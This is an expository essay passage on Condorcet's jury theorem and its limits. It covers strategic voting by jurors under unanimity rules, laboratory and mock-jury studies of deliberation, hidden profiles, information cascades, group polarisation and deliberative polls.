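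People who apply the theorem to values can reply that its assumptions are weaker than they seem. Many policy disputes are partly about empirical facts, such as whether a law would have the effects its supporters expect. As for the moral part, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the facts can be norms that a society has constructed, provided that the norms were in place before the vote and don't depend on how the group decides. Voters also need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

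Voters may not even need to look for a common answer. Suppose that policy X would benefit 600 of 1,000 people, policy Y would benefit the other 400, and each person has a 60% chance of identifying the policy that is better for him and votes accordingly. X then gets 520 votes on average and wins about 90% of the time. This version of the theorem needs only facts about what is good for each person. But it defines the correct policy as the one that benefits more people, however much the others lose.

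The simplest objection is that some questions of value have no correct answer. On those questions a voter has no probability of being right, so the formula does not apply. Another objection accepts that there are moral facts but doubts that people are competent to find them. Estlund argues that systematic prejudices such as racism and sexism could make voters worse than a coin toss on the questions they affect. People who grow up in one society also learn many of the same prejudices, so their errors are likely to be correlated. In that case a larger majority is no more likely to be right, and if voters are right less than half the time, it is more likely to be wrong.

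Disagreements between democracies are some evidence for this doubt. If 601 legislators voted independently with a competence of 0.55, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Two such parliaments voting on the same moral question would reach opposite answers less than 2% of the time. Yet democratic parliaments have reached opposite decisions on euthanasia, same-sex marriage and drugs.

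Defenders can answer that the right policy may depend on a country's wealth or culture. This is plausible for public spending but less so for euthanasia, where the interests at stake are much the same everywhere. The disagreement between parliaments counts against the claim that large democratic majorities are almost certainly right about values. I don't think it refutes every version of the theorem, since Dietrich and Spiekermann's modest version allows each parliament to be only as reliable as the evidence and assumptions its members share.

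Robert Goodin and Spiekermann, who apply the theorem to democracy, suggest that a correct decision could also be one that fits the community's prevailing norms, or one that is right from the majority's point of view. Legislators are probably better than chance at identifying either, partly because they can read opinion polls. But the theorem applies only if they vote on that question, and many vote according to their conscience, their party or their own view of the national interest. Because they are answering different questions, the majority's vote is poor evidence about any one of them.

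Competence is also difficult to measure, because counting how often people are right requires knowing the correct answers. Kohli's experiment used the human majority's answers as the correct ones. If developers did the same for questions of value, the majority would be right by definition, and its agreement with the answers would be no reason to trust it. To treat majority opinion as evidence about values, developers would need an independent standard, such as the judgements people reach after learning more. Otherwise they would have to defend following the majority on grounds of fairness, which requires no assumption about competence.

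## How the votes needed for a verdict change how jurors vote

Condorcet's jury theorem is about majority votes, but most criminal courts require more than a majority to convict. Povilonis (2026) counts 49 American states that require a unanimous jury to convict or acquit. The usual argument for such rules is that they protect the innocent but let more guilty people go.

The size of that trade-off is easy to calculate if jurors vote as their own evidence suggests. Suppose a jury has 12 members, half of all defendants are guilty, and each juror's evidence independently points to the correct verdict 70% of the time. Anything short of the required number of guilty votes counts as an acquittal.

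| Guilty votes needed | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.9% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 0.9% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 74.7% |
| 12 | 0.00005% | 98.6% |

On these figures, a jury that must be unanimous would almost never convict anyone, innocent or guilty. But the calculation assumes that jurors would vote the same way however many votes a verdict required.

### What a juror learns from being pivotal

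In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out that this assumption conflicts with the idea that jurors are rational. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when she is pivotal, meaning that the other jurors' votes leave the verdict up to her, so she should vote as if she is. She is pivotal only if the others have voted in a particular way, and their votes are evidence about the defendant.

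This can matter even under simple majority rule. Suppose three jurors each look for a clue that turns up in 90% of guilty cases and 40% of innocent ones. Finding it multiplies the odds of guilt by 9/4, and not finding it divides them by 6. If the odds start even, a juror who finds the clue should think, on her own evidence, that the defendant is probably guilty. But if the others vote on their own evidence, her vote decides the verdict only when one of them found the clue and the other didn't. The odds of guilt are then 9/4 × 9/4 × 1/6, or about 0.84, so the defendant is slightly more likely to be innocent. She should therefore vote to acquit, even though her own evidence points to guilt and each juror's evidence is right more often than not.

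Unlike the strategic voters in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, these three jurors all want the same thing, the correct verdict.

### Twelve jurors and a unanimity rule

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to unanimous verdicts. In its model, a juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above a threshold, q. At q = 0.5, the juror considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and at q = 0.9, nine times as bad.

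Suppose the same 12 jurors have a threshold of 0.5 and all 12 must vote guilty to convict. The vote of a juror whose evidence points to innocence matters only if the other 11 all vote guilty. If they are voting on their evidence, there are 11 pieces of evidence for guilt and her one for innocence. Hers cancels one of theirs, and the remaining ten give odds of (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, that the defendant is guilty, so she should vote guilty.

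But the other jurors can reason in the same way. If they all vote guilty whatever their evidence, she can learn nothing from their votes and should go back to relying on her own evidence. In the equilibrium (a pattern of voting in which no juror gains by being the only one to change how she votes), jurors with evidence of guilt always vote guilty, and those with evidence of innocence vote guilty with some probability s between 0 and 1.

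A juror then votes guilty with probability g = 0.7 + 0.3s if the defendant is guilty, and h = 0.3 + 0.7s if he is innocent. For jurors with evidence of innocence to be willing to vote either way, the odds of guilt when they are pivotal must exactly equal the odds at which they would convict:

(0.3/0.7) × (g/h)^11 = q/(1 − q).

The first factor reflects the juror's own evidence, and the second reflects what she infers from 11 guilty votes. With q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so g/h must be the eleventh root of 7/3, about 1.080. Solving for s gives 0.824, so jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote guilty about 82% of the time.

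It follows that g is about 0.947 and h about 0.877. All 12 jurors vote to convict an innocent defendant with probability h^12, which is 21%, and they fail to convict a guilty one with probability 1 − g^12, which is 48%. If only 7 votes are required, a pivotal juror with evidence of innocence knows of six pieces of evidence on each side, so she has no reason to vote against her own. The error rates then stay at 4% and 12%, as in the table above, and both are lower than under the unanimity rule.

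A rule requiring 10 votes falls in between: it would convict 13% of innocent defendants and acquit 28% of guilty ones. These figures are calculated by the same method, allowing for the two jurors who vote to acquit when another juror's vote is pivotal.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that, as the jury grows, both kinds of error disappear under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes below 100%, but persist under unanimity. In this example, the share of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity rises from 14% with three jurors to 21% with 12, and approaches 23% as more jurors are added.

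The jurors are not to blame for this. If they all voted according to their evidence, unanimity would acquit 98.6% of guilty defendants, which is worse than the equilibrium by the jurors' own standard. They vote against their evidence because the rule would otherwise ignore most of it, but this recovers only part of what the rule loses.

There are other equilibria too. If everybody always votes to acquit, no single juror can change the verdict, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. Feddersen and Pesendorfer set such cases aside and look for an equilibrium in which jurors with the same evidence behave alike and the evidence affects their votes.

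### A stricter standard of proof

A threshold of 0.5 is too low to represent proof beyond reasonable doubt, and raising it changes the results considerably. In the table, "against the evidence" is the share of jurors with evidence of innocence who vote guilty under unanimity.

| Threshold q | Against the evidence | Unanimity: innocent convicted | Unanimity: guilty acquitted | 7 of 12: innocent convicted | 7 of 12: guilty acquitted |
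|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 21% | 48% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 5% | 70% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 0.5% | 86% | 3% | 19% |

At a threshold of 0.9, unanimity convicts fewer innocent people than the 7-of-12 rule does, as lawyers have long supposed. (The 7-of-12 figures also change in the last row, because a juror with evidence of guilt now sometimes votes to acquit.) So strategic voting produces the paradox in the paper's title only when jurors are fairly willing to convict.

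There is still a case against unanimity, but it now rests on how many guilty defendants unanimity acquits. With the threshold still at 0.9, a rule requiring 8 votes gives every juror a reason to vote on the evidence. It convicts 0.9% of the innocent and acquits 28% of the guilty. Compared with unanimity, it wrongly convicts about one more innocent defendant in every 200, and it convicts well over half of the guilty defendants whom unanimity acquits. Even if a wrongful conviction is as bad as nine wrongful acquittals, the 8-vote rule is much better. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is hundreds of times worse than a wrongful acquittal might disagree, but their threshold would be higher than 0.9.

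### Laboratory juries

The theory doesn't settle whether people reason like this, which is an empirical question. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, a profile of the research, Chen (2002) reports Feddersen's view that the model is abstract and not a claim about how jurors think.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the predictions with coloured balls instead of court cases. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and another held seven blue and three red. The experimenters chose a jar at random, each member of a group privately saw one ball drawn from it, and the group voted on which jar it was. Each member earned more if the group's decision was correct, whichever jar it was, so the threshold was 0.5. Groups had three or six members and decided either by majority or by a rule that required every vote for "red", which therefore stood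 for guilt. Some groups also held a non-binding straw vote first.

Under unanimity and without a straw vote, many members who had seen a blue ball voted red:

| Group size | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% |

Individuals behaved largely as predicted. They voted against their own evidence under the rule that gave them a reason to, and did so more often in the larger groups, though the increase was smaller than the model predicts.

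Wrong decisions for red, the equivalent of convicting the innocent, were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule. The model predicts this for groups of three, with error rates of 14% under unanimity and 22% under majority rule. For groups of six, it wrongly predicts the reverse, with 19% under unanimity and 7% under a rule requiring four votes.

A small departure from the equilibrium is enough to produce this reversal. If members with a blue ball vote red 48% of the time instead of 65%, the chance that all six vote red when the jar is blue falls from 19% to below 7%, because that chance is the product of six probabilities. It falls further if anyone who sees a red ball votes blue by mistake. The same departure raises the chance of missing a red jar from 48% to at least 64%. By voting less strategically than the equilibrium predicts, the groups therefore convicted the "innocent" less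 often but acquitted the "guilty" more often. Because small departures have such large effects, the paper explains its data with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes err.

In theory, jurors who vote in turn need not behave differently from jurors who vote simultaneously, even though they can see the earlier votes. Under unanimity, if a juror has watched four others vote guilty, her vote still changes the verdict only if all the remaining jurors vote guilty too, so she can infer as much from being pivotal as she could in a simultaneous vote. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved in 2000 that the unintuitive predictions also hold when jurors vote in turn. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compares the two procedures in the laboratory and finds that people behave differently under them. They used what they could infer from votes they had seen, but didn't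 reliably use what they could infer from the possibility of being pivotal. This casts some doubt on whether jurors reason as the model assumes, even where it predicts voting rates roughly correctly.

### Mistrials and straw votes

The model also leaves out two features of real juries. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997, a working paper published in a journal in 2000) adds each one separately and finds conditions under which jurors should vote sincerely after all.

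The first addition to the model is the possibility of a mistrial. In the original model, one vote to acquit frees the defendant, but in most American courts it only prevents a verdict, and the prosecution may try the case again. A juror's vote can therefore be pivotal in two cases. It decides between a conviction and a mistrial if the other 11 vote guilty, and between an acquittal and a mistrial if they vote to acquit.

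These possibilities give a juror reasons to vote in opposite ways. Suppose again that everyone votes on evidence that is 70% accurate. A juror whose evidence points to innocence should think it 7/3 times as likely that the other 11 are all for acquittal as that they are all for conviction. If a mistrial is equally bad whether it replaces a correct acquittal or a correct conviction, she does best by voting to acquit, as her evidence suggests.

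Verdicts are then reliable, since a correct unanimous verdict is (7/3)^12, or about 26,000, times as likely as a wrong one. But the jury reaches a verdict in only 1.4% of trials, so the court would need about 72 trials on average to get one. The possibility of a mistrial may explain why jurors would vote honestly, but it can't explain how a jury of 12 comes to agree.

In Coughlan's version, the jurors communicate by holding a straw vote before the real one. If they all report their evidence honestly, each of them knows all 12 pieces of it, and if they also share a threshold, they agree on the verdict. At a threshold of 0.5, they all vote to convict when at least seven report evidence of guilt, and otherwise they all vote to acquit. Unanimity therefore has the same error rates as the 7-of-12 rule, 4% and 12%. Jurors with the same threshold have no reason to lie in the straw vote, because a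 lie could only lead to a worse decision.

The straw votes in Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment fit this account fairly well. Most members used them to report the colour they had seen, and the final votes largely followed the straw-vote totals.

### Jurors with different thresholds

Honesty is harder to sustain when jurors disagree about how much proof is enough. Suppose 11 jurors need a 50% probability of guilt to convict and one needs 90%, everybody knows this, and conviction requires all 12 votes. If seven jurors report evidence of guilt and five report evidence of innocence, the probability of guilt is 84%, so the 11 want to convict and the strict juror refuses. If eight report evidence of guilt, the probability is 97% and she agrees.

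Suppose one of the 11 has evidence that points to innocence. His report makes a difference only if exactly seven others report evidence of guilt. He then wants a conviction, and he can get it by falsely reporting evidence of guilt himself, which brings the number to eight. The others have the same incentive, so the strict juror can't assume their reports are true. Under a 7-of-12 rule, the 11 could convict without her, and she would be the only one with a reason to lie. This gives some support to Feddersen's remark, which Chen quotes, that unanimity doesn't encourage discussion as well as people have thought.

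Coughlan proved that in the standard model jurors cannot all be expected to share their evidence honestly and then vote sincerely if they might still disagree once they had heard everything. Later work mostly makes the difficulty look worse:

- When jurors don't know each other's thresholds, *Communication compatible voting rules* (2013) finds that complete sharing generally survives only very limited differences between them. It also gives a condition under which at most one voting rule permits it.
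- When jurors speak in turn, as people in a room do, honesty is harder still, according to Van Weelden (2008), in *Deliberation Rules and Voting*. A juror who speaks simultaneously with the others needs honesty to pay on average over what they might say. One who speaks last has heard them, and honesty has to pay in each case.

*Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) gives a more hopeful result. It changes the model so that how well the jurors' evidence agrees also matters, and finds that jurors sharing all their evidence can then be an equilibrium in many cases where they might end up disagreeing.

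### When the voting rule stops mattering

Coughlan lets jurors communicate only through a straw vote, while Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative voting*, allow any form of discussion. They find that with discussion, every rule requiring between 2 and 11 votes out of 12 has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes, although different rules can produce different outcomes when jurors don't communicate.

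Suppose a jury can reach some pattern of verdicts by talking and then voting under an 8-vote rule. Under a 10-vote rule, it can hold the same discussion, settle on the verdict that the 8-vote rule would have produced, and have everyone vote for it. If one juror defects, the other 11 votes are still enough, so no juror has a reason to defect. The same argument works for moving from a 10-vote rule to an 8-vote rule. It fails when a verdict requires all 12 votes, because one juror who dislikes the verdict can then block it. The result therefore doesn't cover rules that require unanimity to convict or unanimity to acquit.

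An earlier version of Gerardi and Yariv's paper shows that a single round of public discussion is enough. The theorem shows only that the same outcomes are available under different rules. A jury that needs 10 votes might still settle on a different outcome from a jury that needs seven.

In this construction, jurors who believe that the verdict is wrong vote for it anyway, because they can't stop it. If we require each juror to avoid votes that could only hurt him, the equivalence needs further conditions, which the paper supplies. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* cites the theorem as some support for the philosopher Jon Elster's optimistic description of deliberation, in which rational discussion would make everyone's preferences unanimous and a vote unnecessary. I think the support is weak, because in the theorem only the votes are unanimous, and the jurors may disagree as much as they did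 before.

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested the effect of free discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Groups of nine again guessed which of two jars a ball came from, deciding by simple majority, a two-thirds rule or unanimity. In some groups everyone wanted the correct answer, while in others the payments gave members conflicting interests. Some groups voted without communicating, and others could first exchange any messages they liked by computer.

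Without messages, the voting rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the directions the theory predicts. The differences shrank considerably when members could send messages, and groups made better decisions under every rule, including unanimity, which the equivalence theorem doesn't cover. Members generally sent their messages to the whole group, and what they said predicted the group's choice well.

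They were also more honest than models of conflicting interests predict, consistently revealing what they had seen. This may be partly because "I saw a red ball" is easy to say and interpret, whereas a juror who distrusts a witness has no such simple fact to report.

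## What discussion does to a group's judgements

Each member of Goeree and Yariv's groups had only one simple fact to share, the colour of a ball. People on a jury or at a public meeting have more to discuss, and discussion can affect them in more ways. It can pool information, so that each person votes on what the whole group knows. It can also change people's preferences, or put pressure on a minority to conform, whatever its members privately think. Any of these can make a divided group unanimous, so the verdict alone doesn't show which of them happened.

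### First ballots and final verdicts

The best-known finding about real juries is that the majority's verdict on the first ballot becomes the jury's verdict more than 90% of the time. It comes from *The American Jury* (1966), for which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first ballot. They concluded that deliberation matters little because "the outcome is pre-determined".

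Later work has mostly confirmed this figure. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and found that the initial majority prevailed about 90% of the time. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2008) used questionnaires from 367 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries in which a large majority (8 of 12, for example) first voted to convict went on to convict in 89% of cases, and large majorities for acquittal prevailed in 87%.

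Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion doesn't follow from the number, though. In Coughlan's straw vote, for example, honest jurors with a threshold of 0.5 would all join whichever side had more reports. Any first-ballot majority would then always win purely because the jurors had learned from each other, but it would also always win if the minority just gave in.

Juries may also hold their first ballot after much discussion, in which case the majority on that ballot is partly a product of the discussion. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington watched mock juries deliberate for *Inside the Jury* (1983). According to Devine and colleagues, 28% of these juries voted as soon as they entered the room, while 35% put off voting until they had discussed the evidence at length.

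The size of the majority matters too. Devine and colleagues pooled the results for 12-person juries, most of them mock juries:

| First split (guilty–not guilty) | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–2 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 9–3 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| 8–4 | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| 7–5 | 8% | 21% | 71% |
| 6–6 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| 5–7 | 5% | 67% | 29% |
| 4–8 | 0% | 68% | 32% |
| 3–9 | 0% | 92% | 8% |

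Each row covers only 13 to 38 juries, and mock juries fail to reach a verdict far more often than real ones. Even so, majorities for acquittal clearly prevailed more often than equally large majorities for conviction. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found the same in an earlier analysis of 12 studies, where two-thirds majorities prevailed 94% of the time when they favoured acquittal and 67% when they favoured conviction. One likely reason is that a juror arguing for acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

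Real juries may not lean toward acquittal as mock juries do. Kalven and Zeisel found that 5 of the 10 juries that began evenly split convicted, and a later field study found that 17 of 24 did. Waters and Hans also found no advantage for acquittal. Acquitting may be easier for mock jurors because they know their verdict won't free anyone.

### Persuasion and pressure

Deliberation changes some jurors' minds. Of the jurors whom Waters and Hans studied, 62% said they had changed their minds at some point in the case, and 24% said they had done so during deliberations. The jurors also said what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". On the strictest measure, 38% of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently from the jury. Two looser measures gave 46% and 54%.

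If these jurors had been persuaded, their private verdicts should have matched the jury's, so the answers suggest that some of them gave in without being convinced. But Waters and Hans acknowledge that the question was ambiguous. Some jurors may have reported what they thought before deliberating, or what they would have done if they could have ignored the judge's instructions on the law.

Experiments can test for pressure by changing the social situation without adding evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but far less often if even one actor gave the right answer. American judges can put similar pressure on a deadlocked jury by instructing it to try again to agree. This instruction, nicknamed the "dynamite charge", contains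 no information about the case, but in a mock-jury experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, evenly divided juries that heard it deliberated for less time and reached a verdict more often.

Another experiment in their review varied only who talked to whom. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori formed juries of six that were split four to two in a death-penalty case. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group, where they outnumbered the third member. The juries that met as six from the start usually chose the death penalty. Those that began in threes never did, and most of them reached no verdict. The minority's arguments also got a longer hearing in the group of three, so pressure may not be the whole explanation. Either way, whoever assigned people to the groups could change the outcome without changing the case or the initial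 split.

### Unanimity and jury size

A unanimity rule gives the majority a reason to listen to the minority, since the majority can't reach a verdict without the minority's votes. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington tested this with 69 mock juries of 12, which watched a videotaped murder trial. Some juries needed all 12 votes for a verdict, while others needed 10 or 8. Juries that needed fewer votes finished sooner, and members of small factions spoke less in them.

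The 11 studies of decision rules that Devine and colleagues reviewed had similar results. Juries that don't have to be unanimous tend to stop talking once they have enough votes, and they reach a verdict more often. Jurors who do have to be unanimous tend to be more satisfied and more confident that the verdict was correct. In one experiment, they also disagreed more, showed more emotion and shared more information. The decision rule seems to have only a small effect on the verdicts themselves, and only when the evidence is neither very weak nor very strong.

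The argument from pivotal voting suggested that unanimity can give jurors reasons to vote against their evidence or misreport it. These results complicate that argument, because mock jurors talk for longer under unanimity and small factions get more of the speaking time. But longer discussion isn't necessarily more honest, and none of these studies measured whether jurors disclosed everything they believed.

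In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that state juries, like federal ones, must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos by 10 votes to 2, and the Court had allowed states to accept such verdicts since 1972. The majority relied mainly on the historical meaning of "trial by jury" rather than on research about how juries deliberate.

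The Court had earlier relied on claims about how juries behave when it ruled on their size. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970) it allowed juries of six, saying it saw no evidence that they worked differently from juries of 12. Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia*, it barred juries of fewer than six. Smith and Saks argue in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury* that the Court had by then abandoned its own test and chosen the limit on the justices' say-so alone.

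Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined 17 studies covering 2,061 juries. Juries of 12 deliberated longer than juries of six, failed to reach a verdict more often, were more likely to include members of minority groups and possibly remembered testimony more accurately. (Devine and colleagues, summarising the same analysis, state that larger juries failed less often, which appears to be a mistake.) Members of the smaller juries, however, participated more equally in the discussion. An article from the National Center for State Courts describes a study of 133 California trials in which juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of 12 to have at most one black member.

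Size also affects whether a dissenter has an ally, and having one made a large difference in Asch's experiments. If one person in six would doubt a defendant's guilt, a randomly chosen jury of six has at least two doubters 26% of the time, and a jury of 12 does 62% of the time. Pooled results from Devine and colleagues suggest that this matters. When juries of six began at 5–1 for conviction, 14% reached no verdict. When juries of 12 began at 10–2, the same proportion but with two dissenters, 35% reached no verdict. However, the second figure comes from only 17 juries, and the cases were not the same. Among juries that began with the same proportions in favour of acquittal, about 7% of both sizes reached no verdict.

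### Information that stays unshared

Discussion can help most when members of a group know different things. Suppose three managers are choosing between two applicants, X and Y. X has six strengths and Y has four, all equally important. Every manager knows all four of Y's strengths, but each knows only two of X's, and no two managers know the same ones. Each therefore prefers Y by four strengths to two, and they would vote unanimously for the weaker applicant. If they pooled their information, they would choose X by six to four.

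Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 in an experiment in which groups of students chose among candidates for student president. Groups usually found the best candidate when every member had all the information. When the same information was scattered among the members, most groups chose a worse candidate, even though they could discuss the choice freely. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod analysed 65 such studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

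Groups fail mainly because they talk about what everybody already knows. Part of the reason is probability. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, but a fact known to one person comes up only 30% of the time. In a group of 12, a fact known to everyone comes up almost 99% of the time, while one known to a single person still comes up only 30% of the time. People also arrive with a preference based on the shared facts and tend to defend it, and they find a fact more credible when others can confirm it.

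Jurors all hear the same testimony, so their situation is less extreme than the managers', but they notice and remember different parts of it. In one study that Devine and colleagues review, some mock juries contained only people whose views on the death penalty would allow them to serve in a capital case, while others also included people whom a court would have excluded for their views. The mixed juries remembered the evidence better after deliberating. This fits the idea that a varied group has more to pool, but the experiment tested only one kind of variety in one kind of case.

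### Cascades

Speaking in turn can also hide information. Suppose people take turns to draw a ball privately from one of the laboratory juries' two jars, put it back and guess aloud whether the jar is the mostly red or the mostly blue one. Each earns money for a correct guess. If the first two say "red", the third should say "red" even if her ball was blue, because two red balls outweigh one blue. The fourth learns nothing from the third's guess, since she would have said "red" either way, so he is in the same position and should say "red" too. Economists call this an information cascade. Everyone behaves sensibly, but the group's answer depends on very few of its members' draws.

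If people go by their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade starts as soon as a pair of guesses agrees. Both draws in a pair are correct with probability 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) and both are misleading with probability 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). A long line of people therefore settles on the wrong jar about 16% of the time (0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09)), however many more people join it. A secret majority vote by 11 people would be wrong 8% of the time, and one by 101 people would be wrong less than once in 10,000. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced such cascades in a laboratory experiment published in 1997.

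This is compatible with Dekel and Piccione's result that jurors who vote in turn need not behave differently from those who vote together, because the jurors in their model care only about the group's verdict. Real jurors may also care about looking sensible, so a jury that begins by asking each member aloud for a verdict risks a cascade. It could avoid this by having all its members write their verdicts down first.

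### Groups that already agree

Discussion often moves a group further in the direction it was already leaning, an effect called group polarisation. The abstract of *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a clear case from Colorado. In the experiment, 63 citizens from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in ten small groups, each drawn from one city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each discussion lasted about 15 minutes, and participants recorded their opinions privately before and after it. Each group also tried to agree on a position.

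The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended further apart. The members of each group also agreed more with one another after the discussion. The shift appeared in private answers too, so people were not merely going along with the group in public.

Becoming more extreme is sometimes reasonable. A juror who leans towards guilt has good reason to become more certain on learning that most of the others' evidence points the same way. But this depends on the pieces of evidence being independent, and people from the same political background have often heard the same arguments from the same sources. In such a group, arguments for the popular side are also more likely to come up, and members who want the others' approval have a reason to move towards that side. On a factual question, such as how much the climate is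 warming, Boulder and Colorado Springs could not both have moved towards the truth.

The study was small, with 63 participants, and its groups were like-minded by design. It shows what can happen when people discuss politics with their own side, but not how mixed groups would have behaved.

Some shifts in a group's judgement don't depend on its members agreeing politically. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and compared the sums jurors favoured before and after deliberating. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had first chosen. The paper attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award have an advantage over arguments for a lower one. Taking the median of the jurors' private figures would have avoided the shift.

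Deliberation doesn't reliably remove prejudice either. Devine and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock juries convicted 31% of the time if they had seen emotional news coverage of the case and 11% of the time if they hadn't. Deliberation made the bias worse. In another experiment, deliberation almost eliminated the effect of such coverage when the prosecution's case was weak but increased it when the case was moderately strong. Jurors may find it easier to correct one another when the evidence clearly points against their prejudice.

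### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll tries to prevent these failures. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, which List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe as follows:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the population and invite its members to a weekend meeting.
2. Participants receive briefing materials that set out arguments for and against each policy.
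3. They discuss the issue in small groups to which the organisers assign them at random. Trained moderators make sure that everybody takes part and that nobody dominates, without steering the group towards or away from agreement.
4. The groups put questions to panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with each other.
5. At the end, each participant answers the original questions again.

The results can be very different from those in Colorado. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters in Texas to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them the most.

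List and his co-authors asked whether discussion also protects against majority cycles. A cycle is impossible when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they all fit one shared line of options. In a large group, at least one person's preferences usually don't fit, so the researchers measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line. For the 19 ballots, the best line puts B in the middle and fits everyone except the four C-A-B voters, a share of 15 out of 19, or 0.79. If one of those four switched to C-B-A, the cycle would end but the share would rise only to 0.84, so a group can escape a cycle well before everyone's rankings fit one line.

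The study covered 13 questions from nine deliberative polls. Six of the polls asked Texans about electricity supply. The others concerned the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and the sharing of tax revenue around New Haven, Connecticut. On average, the share rose by 0.10, but the change depended on how much public attention the question had already received and how much participants knew at the end:

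| Earlier public attention | All participants | Better informed at the end | Less informed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 questions) | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate (3 questions) | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High (3 questions) | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

(The last two columns leave out three low-attention questions from polls that tested too little knowledge.) The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on sharing tax revenue, where the options had a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing.

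List and colleagues explain the rise by what they call meta-agreement, or agreement about what the choice is about. People discussing energy might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind power is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then place all three on a line from low cost to low pollution, even if they disagree about the best point on it. In most of the polls, participants disagreed more after discussion. In one Texas poll, 112 of the 156 people with a clear first choice initially favoured the same policy. By the end, the most popular policy was the first choice of only 79 out of 225, yet the share of rankings that fitted a single line had risen from 0.37 to 0.50.

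All 13 questions already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions began, so these results don't show that discussion removed any cycles. On eight of the questions, a different option was the Condorcet winner afterwards. The argument is that cycles become less likely as the share rises, which List and colleagues confirmed with a million randomly generated profiles. The comparison between better- and less-informed participants is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who learn a lot in a weekend may differ in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from New Haven, where the organisers had each half of the participants discuss the two topics in a different order. On tax revenue, most of the change in each half came around the time it discussed that topic.

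### What separates the better results from the worse

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused their different results. They last a weekend instead of 15 minutes per issue, mix people with different views, supply balanced information, use moderators and don't ask the group for a common position.

Experiments in Finland have tested some of these features separately. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä gave like-minded groups briefing materials and trained moderators for a discussion of immigration. The groups did not polarise, and participants who had opposed immigration became more tolerant of it. Later, Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund compared like-minded groups that talked freely with like-minded groups that had a moderator and rules for discussion. The free discussions produced polarisation, and the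 moderator and rules reduced it. So a group may not need a mix of views to avoid polarising if its discussion is well run, although a few experiments in one country are limited evidence.

Different failures of discussion need different remedies. Private ballots before discussion prevent cascades and record what people thought before anyone influenced them. A unanimity rule makes it harder to ignore a minority, but it also increases the pressure on a lone dissenter, because that person alone is blocking the verdict. In a larger group, a dissenter is more likely to have an ally, but a fact that only one member knows is less likely to get attention. A moderator can help by asking each person what they know before asking what they prefer.

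Balanced briefings give participants arguments they would not hear from their own side, but they don't bring out facts that only one participant knows. They also give the organisers a lot of influence, because whoever writes the briefing chooses the options and may suggest the line along which participants come to arrange them. If a briefing is wrong about something important, it misleads all the participants in the same way, so recruiting more of them would not correct the error.

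## Verdicts on connected questions

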